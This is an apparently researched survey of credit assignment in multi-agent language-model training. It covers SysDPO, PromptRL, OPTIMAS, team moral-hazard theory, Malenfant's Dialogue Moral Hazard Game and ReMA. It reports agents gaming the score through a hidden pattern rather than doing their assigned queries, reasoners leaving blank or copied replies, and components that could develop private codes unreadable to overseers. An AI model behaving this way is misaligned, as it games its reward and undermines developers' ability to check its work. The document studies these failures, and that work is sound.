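Here $\text{pref}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. If the judge prefers one answer to another 80% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the system should give the first answer four times as often as the second. Wang and colleagues prove that minimising the Direct loss achieves this if the reference model is uniform, giving every run the same probability, and the data include every combination of message and output. Taken literally, the second condition requires the data to include mismatched pairs, such as an image of a frozen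 lake with a caption about a sunny beach.

The definition of perfect alignment does not refer to the messages. Three results about the messages follow from the SysDPO paper's equations in a few lines of algebra, though they do not appear in the paper.

With a uniform reference model, the ideal solution makes the message irrelevant. The judge compares only outputs, so the minimum of the Direct loss satisfies

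$$\left(\frac{p^*(m, y \mid x)}{p^*(m', y' \mid x)}\right)^{\beta} = \frac{\text{pref}(y \succ y' \mid x)}{\text{pref}(y' \succ y \mid x)}$$

for every pair of runs. The right-hand side contains no messages, so replacing $m$ with any other message cannot change $p^*(m, y \mid x)$. Every message is therefore equally likely whatever the output. The first component writes random text, the second ignores it and answers from $x$ alone, and the system is perfectly aligned although the first component does nothing useful.

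An ordinary reference model changes this. Applying the DPO formula to whole runs gives

$$p^*(m, y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(m, y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Adding this up over all messages gives $p^*(y \mid x)$, which contains the same exponential factor and the same $Z(x)$. Dividing the first by the second removes both:

$$p^*(m \mid x, y) = p_{\text{ref}}(m \mid x, y).$$

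Among runs that end in a given output, training leaves the distribution of messages unchanged. In a made-up example, an untrained planner writes a good plan half the time, and the solver is right after 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones. The reward multiplies the odds of a right answer by 9.

| Invented pipeline | Before training | Ideal solution |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 93% |
| Good plans | 50% | 64% |
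| Right answers after a good plan | 80% | 97% |
| Right answers after a bad plan | 40% | 86% |
| Good plans among runs with right answers | 67% | 67% |

The planner improves somewhat, and the solver learns to succeed despite bad plans. A third of the successful runs still contain a bad plan, however strong the reward is. The two models can't invent a private code, because any pairing of a message and an output that the reference pipeline never produced keeps a probability of zero. This preserves the existing meaning of the messages but doesn't improve it.

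The Sampling variant lacks this protection. If the planner recodes its messages one-to-one, for example by exchanging "add" and "subtract" everywhere, and the solver decodes them before answering, the terms in the sum for $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ are only rearranged and the sum stays the same. The full Sampling loss depends only on this sum and on the reference pipeline's fixed probabilities for outputs, so it is the same whether the plans are readable or scrambled. The approximation with a few sampled messages is not exactly invariant, but it contains no penalty for unfamiliar messages, because their reference probabilities enter the terms for both answers and largely cancel.

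These results describe perfect minima, which require unlimited and diverse data, preferences that fit the assumed formula, and models flexible enough to represent the solution. The second component must also receive the user's input. The image generator doesn't receive that input and draws each image separately, so it could not produce an ordered sequence without using the captions. The first result therefore cannot occur in the image pipeline.

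DPO may also go wrong when the model cannot represent the ideal solution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then finds the closest reward the model can express, where closeness depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data. In one example, three answers are worth 1, 2 and 0, and the model can make the first more likely only by making the second less likely. If most of the data compare the first answer with the third, training makes the first more likely, and the average reward falls below its starting value. In the image pipeline, the captions that training favours could likewise depend on which comparisons are common.

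Real training also starts from pretrained models and stops early. The two-model pipeline reached its best score after about 55 steps and then declined slightly. Scrambling the messages would require the planner and the solver to change together, and a partial change would usually make answers worse. So although the algebra shows that the Sampling loss does not prevent unreadable messages, only experiments on trained teams can show whether they appear.

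### Removing the prompt writer after training

Wang and colleagues froze components during training but did not report removing one afterwards. In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer pipeline with and without its language model, which rewrites the user's prompt before the image generator FLUX.1-dev draws the image. They trained both models with GRPO on a shared reward. On GenEval, which tests whether images have the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions, the trained pipeline scored 0.97. Without the language model, the trained generator still scored 0.94, compared with 0.66 for the original generator.

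The generator could work without the language model because two of the eight images for each training prompt used the user's own wording. When all eight used rewritten prompts, the generator came to depend partly on the language model's style and scored only 0.83 on its own. When one of the eight used the original prompt, the score was even lower, at 0.77. The rewritten prompts soon suited the generator better, so the one image made from the original prompt almost always scored below the group's average, and training discouraged whatever the generator drew from that prompt.

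Results from image editing also show that the components depend on each other. An untrained language model that rewrote the instructions lowered the score of the generator FLUX.1-Kontext from 1.19 to 1.01, whereas joint training raised it to 1.43. A developer who tested the prompt writer before joint training would have concluded that it was harmful. *PromptRL* thus demonstrates co-adaptation in a real pipeline and a simple way to limit it, which is to regularly make one component work without the other.

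### A separate reward for each component

In *OPTIMAS*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) replace the shared signal with a local reward function for each component. The function $r_k$ takes the input and output of component $k$ and returns a number. It should satisfy what they call local–global alignment, which means that if $r_k$ rates one output at least as high as another, the first should lead to a final result that is at least as good on average, with the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

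To train $r_k$, Wu and colleagues run the pipeline up to component $k$, sample two outputs from it and run the remaining components on each. $r_k$ learns to prefer the output that leads to the better final result. Both outputs follow the same earlier steps, so a mistake by an earlier component cannot decide the comparison, but random variation in the later components can. The definition calls for an average over several continuations, but the resource breakdown for one of the pipelines counts only one run per output. Two equally good captions could therefore get different labels because of one bad image, and the reward function has to average out such errors by learning from many pairs.

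Optimas then picks a component at random and optimizes it for its local reward. Depending on the component, it searches for a better prompt, trains the model's weights with reinforcement learning or tries different settings. It keeps the change only if the whole pipeline does better on a small validation set. After each accepted change, it collects new pairs and updates the local rewards, because an output that used to lead to success may no longer do so after another component changes.

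Wu and colleagues tested this on five pipelines. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs in which the local reward was higher for the output with the better expected final result.

| Task | Before | Best competing method | Optimas | Local reward picks the better output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 84.9% |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 65.3% |
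| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 76.6% |
| Questions that need several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 72.4% |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 | 90.6% |

Optimas was the only method that improved all five, but some of the gains are small or uncertain. The product test has 99 cases, so the gain there is about three more correct recommendations. For the questions that need several documents, the score is 50.5 in the main results but only 28.2 in appendix experiments that appear to use the same settings.

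Improving one component at a time can also stop short of the best system. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Optimas converges to a point where changing any single component would not help. The untrained pair in the earlier invented table of planners and solvers is at such a point, because it would improve only if both models were replaced together.

A local reward scores each component's output without running the rest of the pipeline. The score predicts whether the output will help the current pipeline, so an engineer can't use it to check whether the component did its job correctly. For example, a well-trained local reward will rate a planner's private shorthand highly if the solver understands it. The same plan can get a different rating if the solver changes, even though the change doesn't affect whether the plan is correct by a written standard.

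Local rewards can still show what training encourages. In the pipeline for questions that need several documents, the local reward for the answer-writing component came to favour short outputs, and the optimised prompt explicitly limited their length. Wu and colleagues trace this to the final score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and so penalises extra words. An engineer could infer that the component was adapting to the scoring rule, but would have to check separately whether its answers were true.

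In these pipelines, GPT-4o's scores were a poor substitute for the local rewards. Wu and colleagues gave the model 20 examples and asked it to score outputs from the components. It gave the higher score to whichever of two outputs was more useful to later components only 49.5% of the time on average, which is about chance. A stronger model might do better.

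## The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game: team-incentive theory tested on language models

The components that Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues trained lost no reward by doing their jobs. In a human team, each member bears the whole burden of their own effort but shares the proceeds with everyone else. Economists have explained why such teams tend to do too little, and a 2026 experiment put language models into a game built on their theory. The theory bears on blame because a component's neglect of its job may be a sensible response to the payoffs its developer chose.

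### Why sharing the output weakens effort

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described the problem in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). In their example, two workers lift heavy cargo into trucks together. Their employer can weigh what they load but cannot tell from the total how much each contributed. A worker who slacks off enjoys all of the extra leisure but bears only part of the loss. Alchian and Demsetz proposed a monitor who watches the workers and keeps whatever is left after paying them, which gives the monitor a reason to watch closely.

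Moral hazard arises when an action is a burden to the person who takes it and others cannot observe it. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström asked whether a pay rule could solve this problem without a monitor. He proved that none can if the team must divide exactly what it produces. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) fills in the gaps in the proof and lists its assumptions.

There are $n > 1$ agents. Agent $i$ chooses an effort $a_i$ that nobody else sees, at a cost of $v_i(a_i)$. Everyone sees the team's output $x(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which rises with each agent's effort and involves no luck. Returns to effort do not increase as effort grows, and its marginal cost does not fall. Each agent cares only about pay minus the cost of effort. A sharing rule pays agent $i$ the amount $s_i(x)$, and it must balance the budget:

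$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x) = x \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Efficient efforts maximize the surplus, $x(a) - \sum_i v_i(a_i)$. By the theorem, if every agent's efficient effort is above zero, no balanced rule makes these efforts a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only their own effort.

For smooth pay rules, the proof is short. Write $D_i x$ for the extra output from a little more effort by agent $i$. Efficiency requires $D_i x = v_i'$, so that this extra output equals the added disutility of the effort. But an agent maximising their own payoff sets $s_i'(x)\, D_i x = v_i'$. Both equations hold only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, meaning that each agent receives all of any extra output. Under a balanced rule, the agents' shares of extra output add up to 1, so they cannot all equal 1 when there are two or more agents.

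Border calls this a "fake proof" because a pay rule can also have jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. The full proof covers those too. Suppose one agent slacks and output falls by a small amount $\varepsilon$ below the efficient level. Pay depends only on output, so the rule cannot single out the culprit and must make slacking unprofitable for every agent who could have done it. Near the efficient point, an agent who lowers output by $\varepsilon$ saves almost $\varepsilon$ in effort. Each agent's pay must therefore fall by almost $\varepsilon$, which makes the total cut almost $n\varepsilon$. But a balanced rule pays out exactly what the team produces, so total pay can fall by only $\varepsilon$.

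Suppose two agents jointly produce an output of $e_1 + e_2$, where $e_i$ is agent $i$'s effort, and each bears a cost of $e_i^2/2$. An extra unit of effort adds one unit of output, and its marginal cost is $e_i$, so the efficient effort is 1. Output is then 2, the total cost is 1 and the surplus is 1. If the agents split the output equally, each gets half of any extra unit and stops at an effort of 1/2. Output falls to 1, the total cost to 0.25 and the surplus to 0.75. Both would be better off if both worked harder, but neither gains by working harder alone. With ten such agents and equal shares, each stops at an effort of 0.1 and the team achieves 19% of the possible surplus.

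Holmström's remedy is to add an outsider who breaks the balanced budget. In the example, the outsider could promise each agent 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. An agent whose partner makes an effort of 1 then earns 0.9 for work that costs 0.5, and loses the whole payment by doing any less. The outsider does not have to monitor either agent's effort. But it is also an equilibrium for both agents to do nothing, because an agent with an idle partner would have to do work that costs 2 to earn 0.9. The outsider also gains when the team falls just short, keeping 1.9 at an output of 1.9 but only 0.2 at an output of 2, so it could profitably pay one agent to slack.

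The result depends on the assumptions. In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) showed that Holmström's remedy does not generally work when agents dislike risk, but that such agents can sometimes reach efficient effort under a balanced budget. This uses a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when output is low. *Joint Production in Teams* considers output with several separately measured dimensions and finds that, with enough of them, an efficient balanced rule almost always exists. When each agent chooses one effort level, its formula requires three dimensions for a team of two agents and two dimensions for larger teams.

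More measurements help only if they carry information about effort. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the exact condition. Suppose that a contract already depends on a result $x$. Adding a signal $y$ does not improve it if

$$f(x, y \mid e) = g(x \mid e)\, h(y \mid x),$$

because $y$ then reveals nothing about the effort $e$ that $x$ has not already revealed. Holmström's example is burglary insurance. If precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much damage it does, the customer should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the damage, however large.

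In a pipeline of language models, the intermediate messages are the obvious extra signals. A developer can usually read all of them, so a planner's work is not hidden the way a cargo loader's effort is. But a message helps judge the planner only if someone can tell a good plan from a bad one, which again requires a checkable role.

### What carries over to training

A trainer can give the full reward to every component because a reward in training is only a number, whereas an employer has to divide money among workers. If each agent in the two-agent example received the whole output $e_1 + e_2$, each would choose an effort of 1, the efficient level. An employer who paid this way would lose money, because the payments would total 4 for an output of 2. The shared reward described earlier gives every component the full amount, so Holmström's theorem gives no reason to expect components trained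 on a shared reward to slack.

Free-riding, or contributing little while receiving the team's reward, then needs another cause. One possible cause is a fault in the learning signal, as happened with a reasoning agent in the ReMA system. Another is a penalty that falls on one component alone, such as a deduction for every token it writes. Suppose a reviewer's checks raise a coding pipeline's success rate from 70% to 80%, and the developer deducts 0.2 from the reviewer's reward for each full check. The reviewer earns more by approving everything unread, even though it receives the full team reward. If the deduction were 0.05, it would earn more by checking.

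Whether approving without reading counts as a failure depends on what the deduction represents. If 0.2 reflects the resources a check actually uses, checking is not worthwhile. If the developer picked the number only to discourage rambling, the fault lies in the reward. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare specifying a reward to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. They also warn that developers cannot be sure what an AI agent is optimising, so a theory of self-interested people may predict its behaviour badly.

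### A game in which warnings are costly

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested the prediction with the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. This is one synthetic game by one author. In its basic form, the models read a description of the payoffs and act on it without being trained on the game.

Each of two agents owns a case with several options, one of which is unsafe. The agent can see how much each option is worth, but only the other agent can find out which one is unsafe, by paying for a query. In one of Malenfant's examples, Agent 1 can choose A (worth 13), C (8), B (6) or D (2). Option A is unsafe, so the right choice is C.

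In the work stage, each agent either answers an easy question about its own case or queries the other agent's case. An agent that queried can then post a warning on a public board. Finally, both agents read the board and choose an option. The team succeeds only if each agent chooses its best safe option.

An agent earns 0.35 for a correct answer to the easy question, 0.15 for choosing its own best safe option and 0.50 if the team succeeds. A query costs 0.10 and also means giving up the easy question. The score for the whole run is the average of the two agents' payoffs. Malenfant works out these payoffs for the first agent, assuming that agents pass on and use warnings correctly and that an agent without a warning chooses wrongly:

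| First agent's payoff | Partner queries | Partner answers the easy question |
|---|---|---|
| **Queries** | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| **Answers the easy question** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

At these payoffs, the game is a stag hunt, in which both agents do best by cooperating but each has a safe alternative. It does not yet contain Holmström's problem, because an agent whose partner queries does better by querying too. The difficulty is trust, since querying is the better choice only if the partner is more than 90% likely to query. In a group of ten, each agent would need to be about 98.8% likely to query.

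Raising the query cost to 0.20 produces the conflict that Holmström described. Two agents that both query now get 0.45 each, which is still more than the 0.35 each would get if both answered the easy question. But an agent can raise its own payoff from 0.45 to 0.50 by leaving the querying to its partner. This conflict exists at any query cost between 0.15 and 0.30. Above 0.30, querying is no longer worthwhile even for the team.

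### Which models followed their private interest

To separate incentives from trust, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script. The team now succeeds if the tested model queries and fails if it does not, and the model gets its 0.15 either way. Team success is worth 1.0 in total, of which the model receives a share $\alpha$. With a query cost of $k$, the model's private gain from querying is

$$\alpha - 0.35 - k.$$

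It should therefore start querying when its share reaches the boundary $\alpha^*(k) = 0.35 + k$. At a cost of $k = 0.10$, the boundary is 45%. The highest cost in the experiment was 0.40, so a query always gained the team more than it cost.

Malenfant tested five models on 67 combinations of cost and share, with 3,015 decisions per model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The table lists the predicted boundary and the share at which each model began to query more than half the time. It also shows how often each model queried when its private gain was slightly negative, zero or slightly positive.

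| Model | Average distance from boundary | Gain of −0.05 | Gain of 0 | Gain of +0.05 | All negative gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | – | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | – | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

Sol and Nemotron followed their private interest almost perfectly. The difference between their distances mostly reflects what they did at exact ties, because Malenfant interpolated between shares 0.05 apart. Muse and Fable queried more than half the time in every combination, so they have no boundary to measure. Opus switched close to the predicted point, but its small distance doesn't reflect the many queries it made further below the boundary, where it gave up more of its own payoff.

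The models that queried at a loss understood the payoffs. Asked separately which action paid more, Nemotron was right 99.7% of the time and the other four always were. Malenfant also asked for a one-line reason with each decision. When querying would lower its payoff by 0.05, Fable typically acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. Muse sometimes gave the same kind of reason and sometimes followed the payoffs. These reasons may not be the real causes of the decisions. The game also labels the hidden option "unsafe", and with a neutral word the models might have sacrificed their own payoff less often.

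If Sol declines to query because its share is too small, it fails to do a job the team needs done. But declining is also the better choice for Sol under the stated payoffs, so a developer who wants more warnings should change the payoffs before replacing the model.

### The full game with two live agents

When a second copy of the model replaced the script, the agents followed their individual incentives less closely. At query costs of 0.20 and 0.25, where an agent gains by leaving the work to its partner, Sol still queried about 80% of the time. Its query rate fell to 4.4% only at a cost of 0.40, where querying was no longer worthwhile even for the team. Opus queried a little more than half the time at 0.20 and 0.25. Because both agents have to do their part, team success rates were lower than the query rates, at 58% to 67% for Sol and about 30% for Opus.

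Fable had almost always queried when paired with the scripted partner, but in the full game it queried only 26.7% of the time at the standard cost of 0.10 and 5.6% at 0.15, possibly because the script guarantees that a query will help, whereas a live partner may ignore the warning. Whatever the reason, a model's willingness to bear a cost for its partner in one version of the game did not predict its behavior in another.

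Such failures can be located in the game because a program can mark each stage separately. It can check a warning against the option that is unsafe, without looking at the final choice. Across a range of query costs, team rewards and group sizes, the small open model Gemma-2-2B queried 77.8% of the time on average, but only 9.2% of its chances to pass on information ended in a correct warning and a correct choice. A larger reward for querying would not have addressed the failures after the query. Muse often failed because its agents did not complete every stage in the required format, which fewer than half managed at the standard payoffs.

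The team score alone does not show these differences. In groups of ten, Opus and Nemotron both had a success rate of zero. Opus's query rate fell from 90.0% in pairs to 14.7%. Nemotron queried at about the same moderate rate as in pairs, but ten agents almost never all chose correctly in the same run. Sol's query rate was 96.0%, and its team success of 68.9% is close to what ten independent agents with 96% accuracy would achieve. A shared reward would give all of these failed runs zero for team success.

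### Prompt optimisation finds a way around the queries

Malenfant then optimised the models' prompts for the score of the whole run, using a method called GEPA. The model plays a batch of games, reads its own decisions and scores, and proposes better instructions. GEPA keeps the instructions that score best. The model's weights do not change, so this is not joint training in the sense used in earlier sections.

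For Muse, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of agents that queried fell from 51.1% to 0.3%, so the agents had almost stopped doing the work the game was supposed to require.

The explanation is that in every case Malenfant generated, the option with the highest visible value was the unsafe one. This pattern wasn't stated in any single game, and GEPA did not see the hidden labels, but it could find the pattern from the scores of many games. After each of three separate optimisation runs, Muse's prompts contained the same rule, which was to treat the highest-valued option as unsafe and choose the next one.

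This rule also scores higher than honest teamwork. A team that queries, warns and decides perfectly scores $0.15 + 0.50 - 0.10 = 0.55$. A team that uses the rule can also answer the easy questions and score $0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00$. In his lecture, Holmström mentions a human parallel at the bank Wells Fargo, where large bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. Muse's agents, however, did not break the game's rules, since the score rewarded right choices and querying was only one way to make them.

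To find out what the new prompts relied on, Malenfant froze them and changed where the unsafe option appeared. In one version its position was unrelated to the visible values, and in another the lowest-valued option was always unsafe. Queries worked as before in both.

| Team success | Highest-valued option unsafe | No relation to value | Lowest-valued option unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, original prompt | 22.2% | 89.1% | 100% |
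| Muse, three GEPA prompts | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Opus, original prompt | 77.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Opus, GEPA prompt that leads to queries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus, two GEPA prompts that rarely do | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |

The last version is easy for an agent with no special instructions, because the highest-valued option is now both safe and best. The optimised Muse agents kept choosing the second-highest option, which was safe but not the best available, so they never achieved team success.

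The Opus results show even more clearly that team success in the original game does not reveal how the agents divide the work. Opus was optimised three times for the same score and reached 100% each time, but its agents queried at every opportunity with one prompt and almost never with the other two. Nemotron's three prompts split in the same way. Similarly, the module networks described earlier could give right answers even when some modules did not do the jobs they were named for.

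The shortcut also makes it harder to assign blame for failures after the cases change. An agent that never queries has neglected its role, but it did the same in every earlier run, when the team succeeded. If blame requires an unusual mistake, the log contains none. The unusual event was the change in the cases, which turned the agent's usual omission into a cause of failure.

Not every model took the shortcut. Optimisation raised team success for the open model OLMo3.1-32B to 91.1%, with queries made at 98.4% of opportunities. Qwen3.6-27B, another open model, reached 77.1% with no queries. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the evidence is too uncertain to conclude whether its prompts depended on the hidden pattern.

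Malenfant also trained the weights of several open models, but not on the team score. Some learned to imitate scripted runs with queries and warnings, and others received rewards for matching the target action at each stage. Imitation raised SmolLM3-3B's team success from 0.9% to 64.7%. Qwen3-0.6B learned to query but not to pass on and use what it found, so its success rate stayed below 1%. These experiments show that models can learn the intended roles, at least in part, from examples. They don't show whether training weights on the team score alone would lead to the same shortcut as GEPA.

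### Rewarding queries for what they change

Malenfant's own remedy is CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer). It still uses GEPA to propose new prompts, but changes the practice cases and how it scores the prompts.

CREDIT presents each practice case in four versions that look identical to the agents. For each agent, the unsafe option is either the highest-valued or the second-highest, which gives four combinations for two agents. Any fixed rule based on visible values fails in at least one version, so the agents need the hidden information to succeed in all four.

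It then replays each version with and without an agent's query. Let $R_Q$ be the score of the run with the query, and $R_a$ the score if the agent takes local action $a$ instead. In hidden version $h$, the query's net value is

$$V(h) = R_Q(h) - \max_a R_a(h).$$

This comparison includes the cost of the query and the reward the agent gave up to make it. The query earns credit only if the agent queries in all four versions and $V(h)$ is positive in each. The credit is the smallest of the four values.

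CREDIT first optimises one stage at a time. It improves the instructions for querying while a program supplies correct warnings and a partner that responds to them. Next, it improves the instructions for writing warnings after a forced query, and then the instructions for using a correct warning. Without this separation, a good query could look worthless because the partner ignored the warning. Finally, CREDIT optimises the whole team while the agents play the entire game themselves.

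With each of Muse's three CREDIT prompts, the agents queried, warned correctly and succeeded as a team in 100% of test games, wherever the unsafe option appeared. Opus did equally well, but the smaller open models improved less. In the original game, OLMo-7B's agents queried 99.0% of the time but succeeded as a team only 42.2% of the time, because they often failed to pass on or use the information. After ordinary GEPA, their team success rate was 2.9%.

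Credit for useful queries may have mattered less than CREDIT's name suggests. Malenfant gives the example of a team that always queries and scores 0.55. If one agent skips its query and its partner chooses wrongly, the score falls to 0.20, so the query was worth 0.35. But in another hidden version, the uninformed partner guesses right and the score rises to 0.775, so the query's value is −0.225. CREDIT takes the smallest value and sets negative ones to zero, so the query gets no credit. Such a team still reaches the overall score of 0.60 at which CREDIT stops optimising, because most of that score depends on valid answers, queries and correct use of warnings. All three Opus runs ended with this profile. The case design, the separate lessons and the requirement to query therefore seem to explain Opus's success better than the counterfactual credit does.

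CREDIT also preserved the querying role where it had become useless. When the lowest-valued option was always unsafe, Opus's agents still queried every time, although their queries never improved the score over the best run without one. In the same setting, only 7.3% of Muse's queries improved the score. An engineer can easily check these agents' roles, but the team makes queries it does not need.

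The method also requires knowing a lot about the task. Malenfant could generate the four versions and the correct warnings and final choices automatically because the game's program decides which option is unsafe. A developer whose pipeline answers open-ended questions would first have to define a useful query or a correct warning, and people might have to label the examples by hand.

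## ReMA: a reasoning agent that stopped contributing

An agent in Malenfant's game could benefit from not doing its job, and Malenfant did not train any weights on the team's score. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, trained the weights of two agents on final answers and penalized neither for effort. A later study found that one of the two had almost stopped contributing.

### Two prompts, one set of weights

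ReMA (Reinforced Meta-thinking Agents) solves mathematics problems through a conversation. A "meta-thinking" agent, here called the planner, sets out a strategy and monitors progress. A reasoning agent, the reasoner, carries out the detailed steps. Each turn consists of a message $m_t$ from the planner and a reply $y_t$ from the reasoner, and both agents can read everything before it:

$$x \to m_1 \to y_1 \to m_2 \to y_2 \to \dots \to y_T.$$

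The planner ends the conversation with a finishing tag, and the reasoner then states the answer. Both agents run on the same weights and differ only in their prompts. A run earns a reward of 1 only if the last reply is right and the planner has used the tag. GRPO converts this reward into an advantage and applies it to every turn of both agents.

The prompts do little to keep the two jobs apart. In a simpler version of ReMA, with one message and one reply, Wan and colleagues told the planner not to answer the question and penalised it for including a marked final answer. The multi-turn planner's prompt does not forbid answering, so the planner can do all the arithmetic itself without breaking a rule.

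Wan and colleagues had already found that, under some limits on the length and number of turns, the multi-turn system produced empty replies after a few turns. In a one-turn experiment, the planner could split a problem into parts, rewrite it or pass it on without comment. Models with 8 billion parameters adapted their choice to the difficulty of the problem, but models with 1 billion soon passed everything on without comment. They attribute this to a penalty for badly formatted messages, which gave the planner its own incentive to add nothing, because an empty message easily avoids the penalty.

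### Blank and copied replies

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after training, the reasoner in multi-turn ReMA often left its intermediate replies blank, or summarised or copied the planner's message.

One problem was to count the arrangements of the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated $7!/2! = 2520$. The reasoner sent a blank reply. The planner then ended the conversation, and the reasoner gave 2520 as the answer. The correct answer is $7!/(2!\,2!) = 1260$.

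Zhang and colleagues compare four set-ups on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems:

| Set-up | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Untrained agents | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA, with prompts against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues | 78.4% |

The fall from 75.0% to 74.4% after ReMA training is a difference of three problems, too few to show that training did harm. These scores may not describe the multi-turn team, because Wan and colleagues report 75.0% for a single model prompted to reason step by step and 74.4% for the one-turn version of ReMA with two separate copies of the model. The stronger evidence that the reasoning agent stopped contributing comes from its replies and from a measurement of their influence.

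### Measuring influence by hiding a turn

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied the reasoning of single models by blocking all attention to one sentence and recording how the predictions for later sentences changed. Zhang and colleagues apply the method to whole turns by hiding one agent's step $s_t$ and comparing the model's predictions for the next step, $s_{t+1}$, with and without $s_t$.

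The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ with the step visible and $q(w)$ its probability with the step hidden. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the model gives the first a probability of 90% with the reasoner's reply visible and 50% with it hidden. The divergence is then 0.37. If the reply is blank, hiding it should barely change the probabilities, so the divergence should be close to zero.

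In the untrained team, both agents had substantial influence. After ReMA training, the reasoner had much less influence than the planner. The prompts against trivial replies narrowed the gap but did not restore the reasoner's original influence. They also told the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner, so they changed both agents' jobs. In a longer training run, the reasoner's influence rose slightly at first and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew.

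The measure can miss useful work. It measures effects only one step ahead, so it gives little credit to a calculation that matters three turns later. It can't score the reasoner's last reply, because nothing follows it. And if the planner has already written the right number, a reasoner that carefully confirms it may change the next prediction very little. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises when several causes are each sufficient. They also warn that hiding part of a model's text puts the model in conditions it did not encounter in training.

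They checked the method on 20 pieces of mathematical reasoning against a slower one, which repeatedly replaces a sentence and regenerates the rest. The average rank correlation between the two was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Under the slower method, sentences that set out a plan affected the final answer more than calculations did. A planner might therefore outscore a reasoner even if both did their jobs equally well, so the reasoner's decline from its own untrained level is stronger evidence that it stopped contributing than the gap between the agents is.

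### Does dividing by the number of turns explain it?

Zhang and colleagues trace the idleness to a detail of the training objective. Multi-turn GRPO averages the updates from a run's turns so that long conversations do not dominate training. Let $T(\tau)$ be the number of turns in run $\tau$, and $Z_t(\tau)$ the update that turn $t$ would contribute without the averaging. Its actual contribution is

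$$g_t(\tau) = \frac{Z_t(\tau)}{T(\tau)}.$$

Their theorem compares a short run $S$ and a long run $L$ that start from the same conversation so far and end with the same reward. Let $\kappa = \|Z_t(L)\| / \|Z_t(S)\|$, the size of the long run's undivided update relative to the short run's. Then

$$\frac{\|g_t(S)\|}{\|g_t(L)\|} = \frac{T_L}{T_S} \cdot \frac{1}{\kappa},$$

so the short run gets the larger update whenever $\kappa < T_L/T_S$. For runs of 2 and 6 turns, the threshold is 3. If the undivided updates are equally large, so that $\kappa = 1$, a turn in the short run counts three times as much as one in the long run. At $\kappa = 2$ it counts 1.5 times as much, and at $\kappa = 4$ the long run's update is larger.

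To connect this with idleness, Zhang and colleagues counted turns during the first 20 training steps. Runs with blank or copied replies had fewer turns on average, and they conclude that training reinforced these runs more strongly.

However, the theorem concerns only the size of an update, and a failed run's update pushes the other way. Zhang and colleagues write that training penalises the shorter of two failed runs less, but their formula implies that it penalises the shorter run more. Four invented runs on one question, two right and two wrong, show the effect when $\kappa = 1$:

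| Run | Advantage | Divided by turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 turns, right | +1 | +0.50 |
| 2 turns, wrong | −1 | −0.50 |
| 6 turns, right | +1 | +0.17 |
| 6 turns, wrong | −1 | −0.17 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe the same pattern in GRPO, where dividing by the number of tokens favours shorter correct answers and longer incorrect ones.

In the table, the updates for the short runs cancel, and so do those for the long runs. The same happens on average whenever short and long runs are equally likely to succeed on a question, because the average advantage of each is then zero. If one kind succeeds more often, the average update favours it, short or long. Dividing by turns therefore doesn't by itself bias training toward short conversations.

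It can do so if the number of turns depends on success. Suppose a lazy habit leads to right answers after 2 turns and wrong ones after 6, perhaps because the planner keeps going when it is stuck. One success and one failure then add up to $+0.50 - 0.17 = +0.33$ in favour of the habit, although it works only half the time. The turn counts combine successful and failed runs, so they do not show whether this happened.

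The division also applies equally to both agents, so it can't explain why only the reasoner stopped contributing. The speaking order might explain it, because the planner writes first and can solve the whole problem before the reasoner contributes anything.

### Lazy agents before language models

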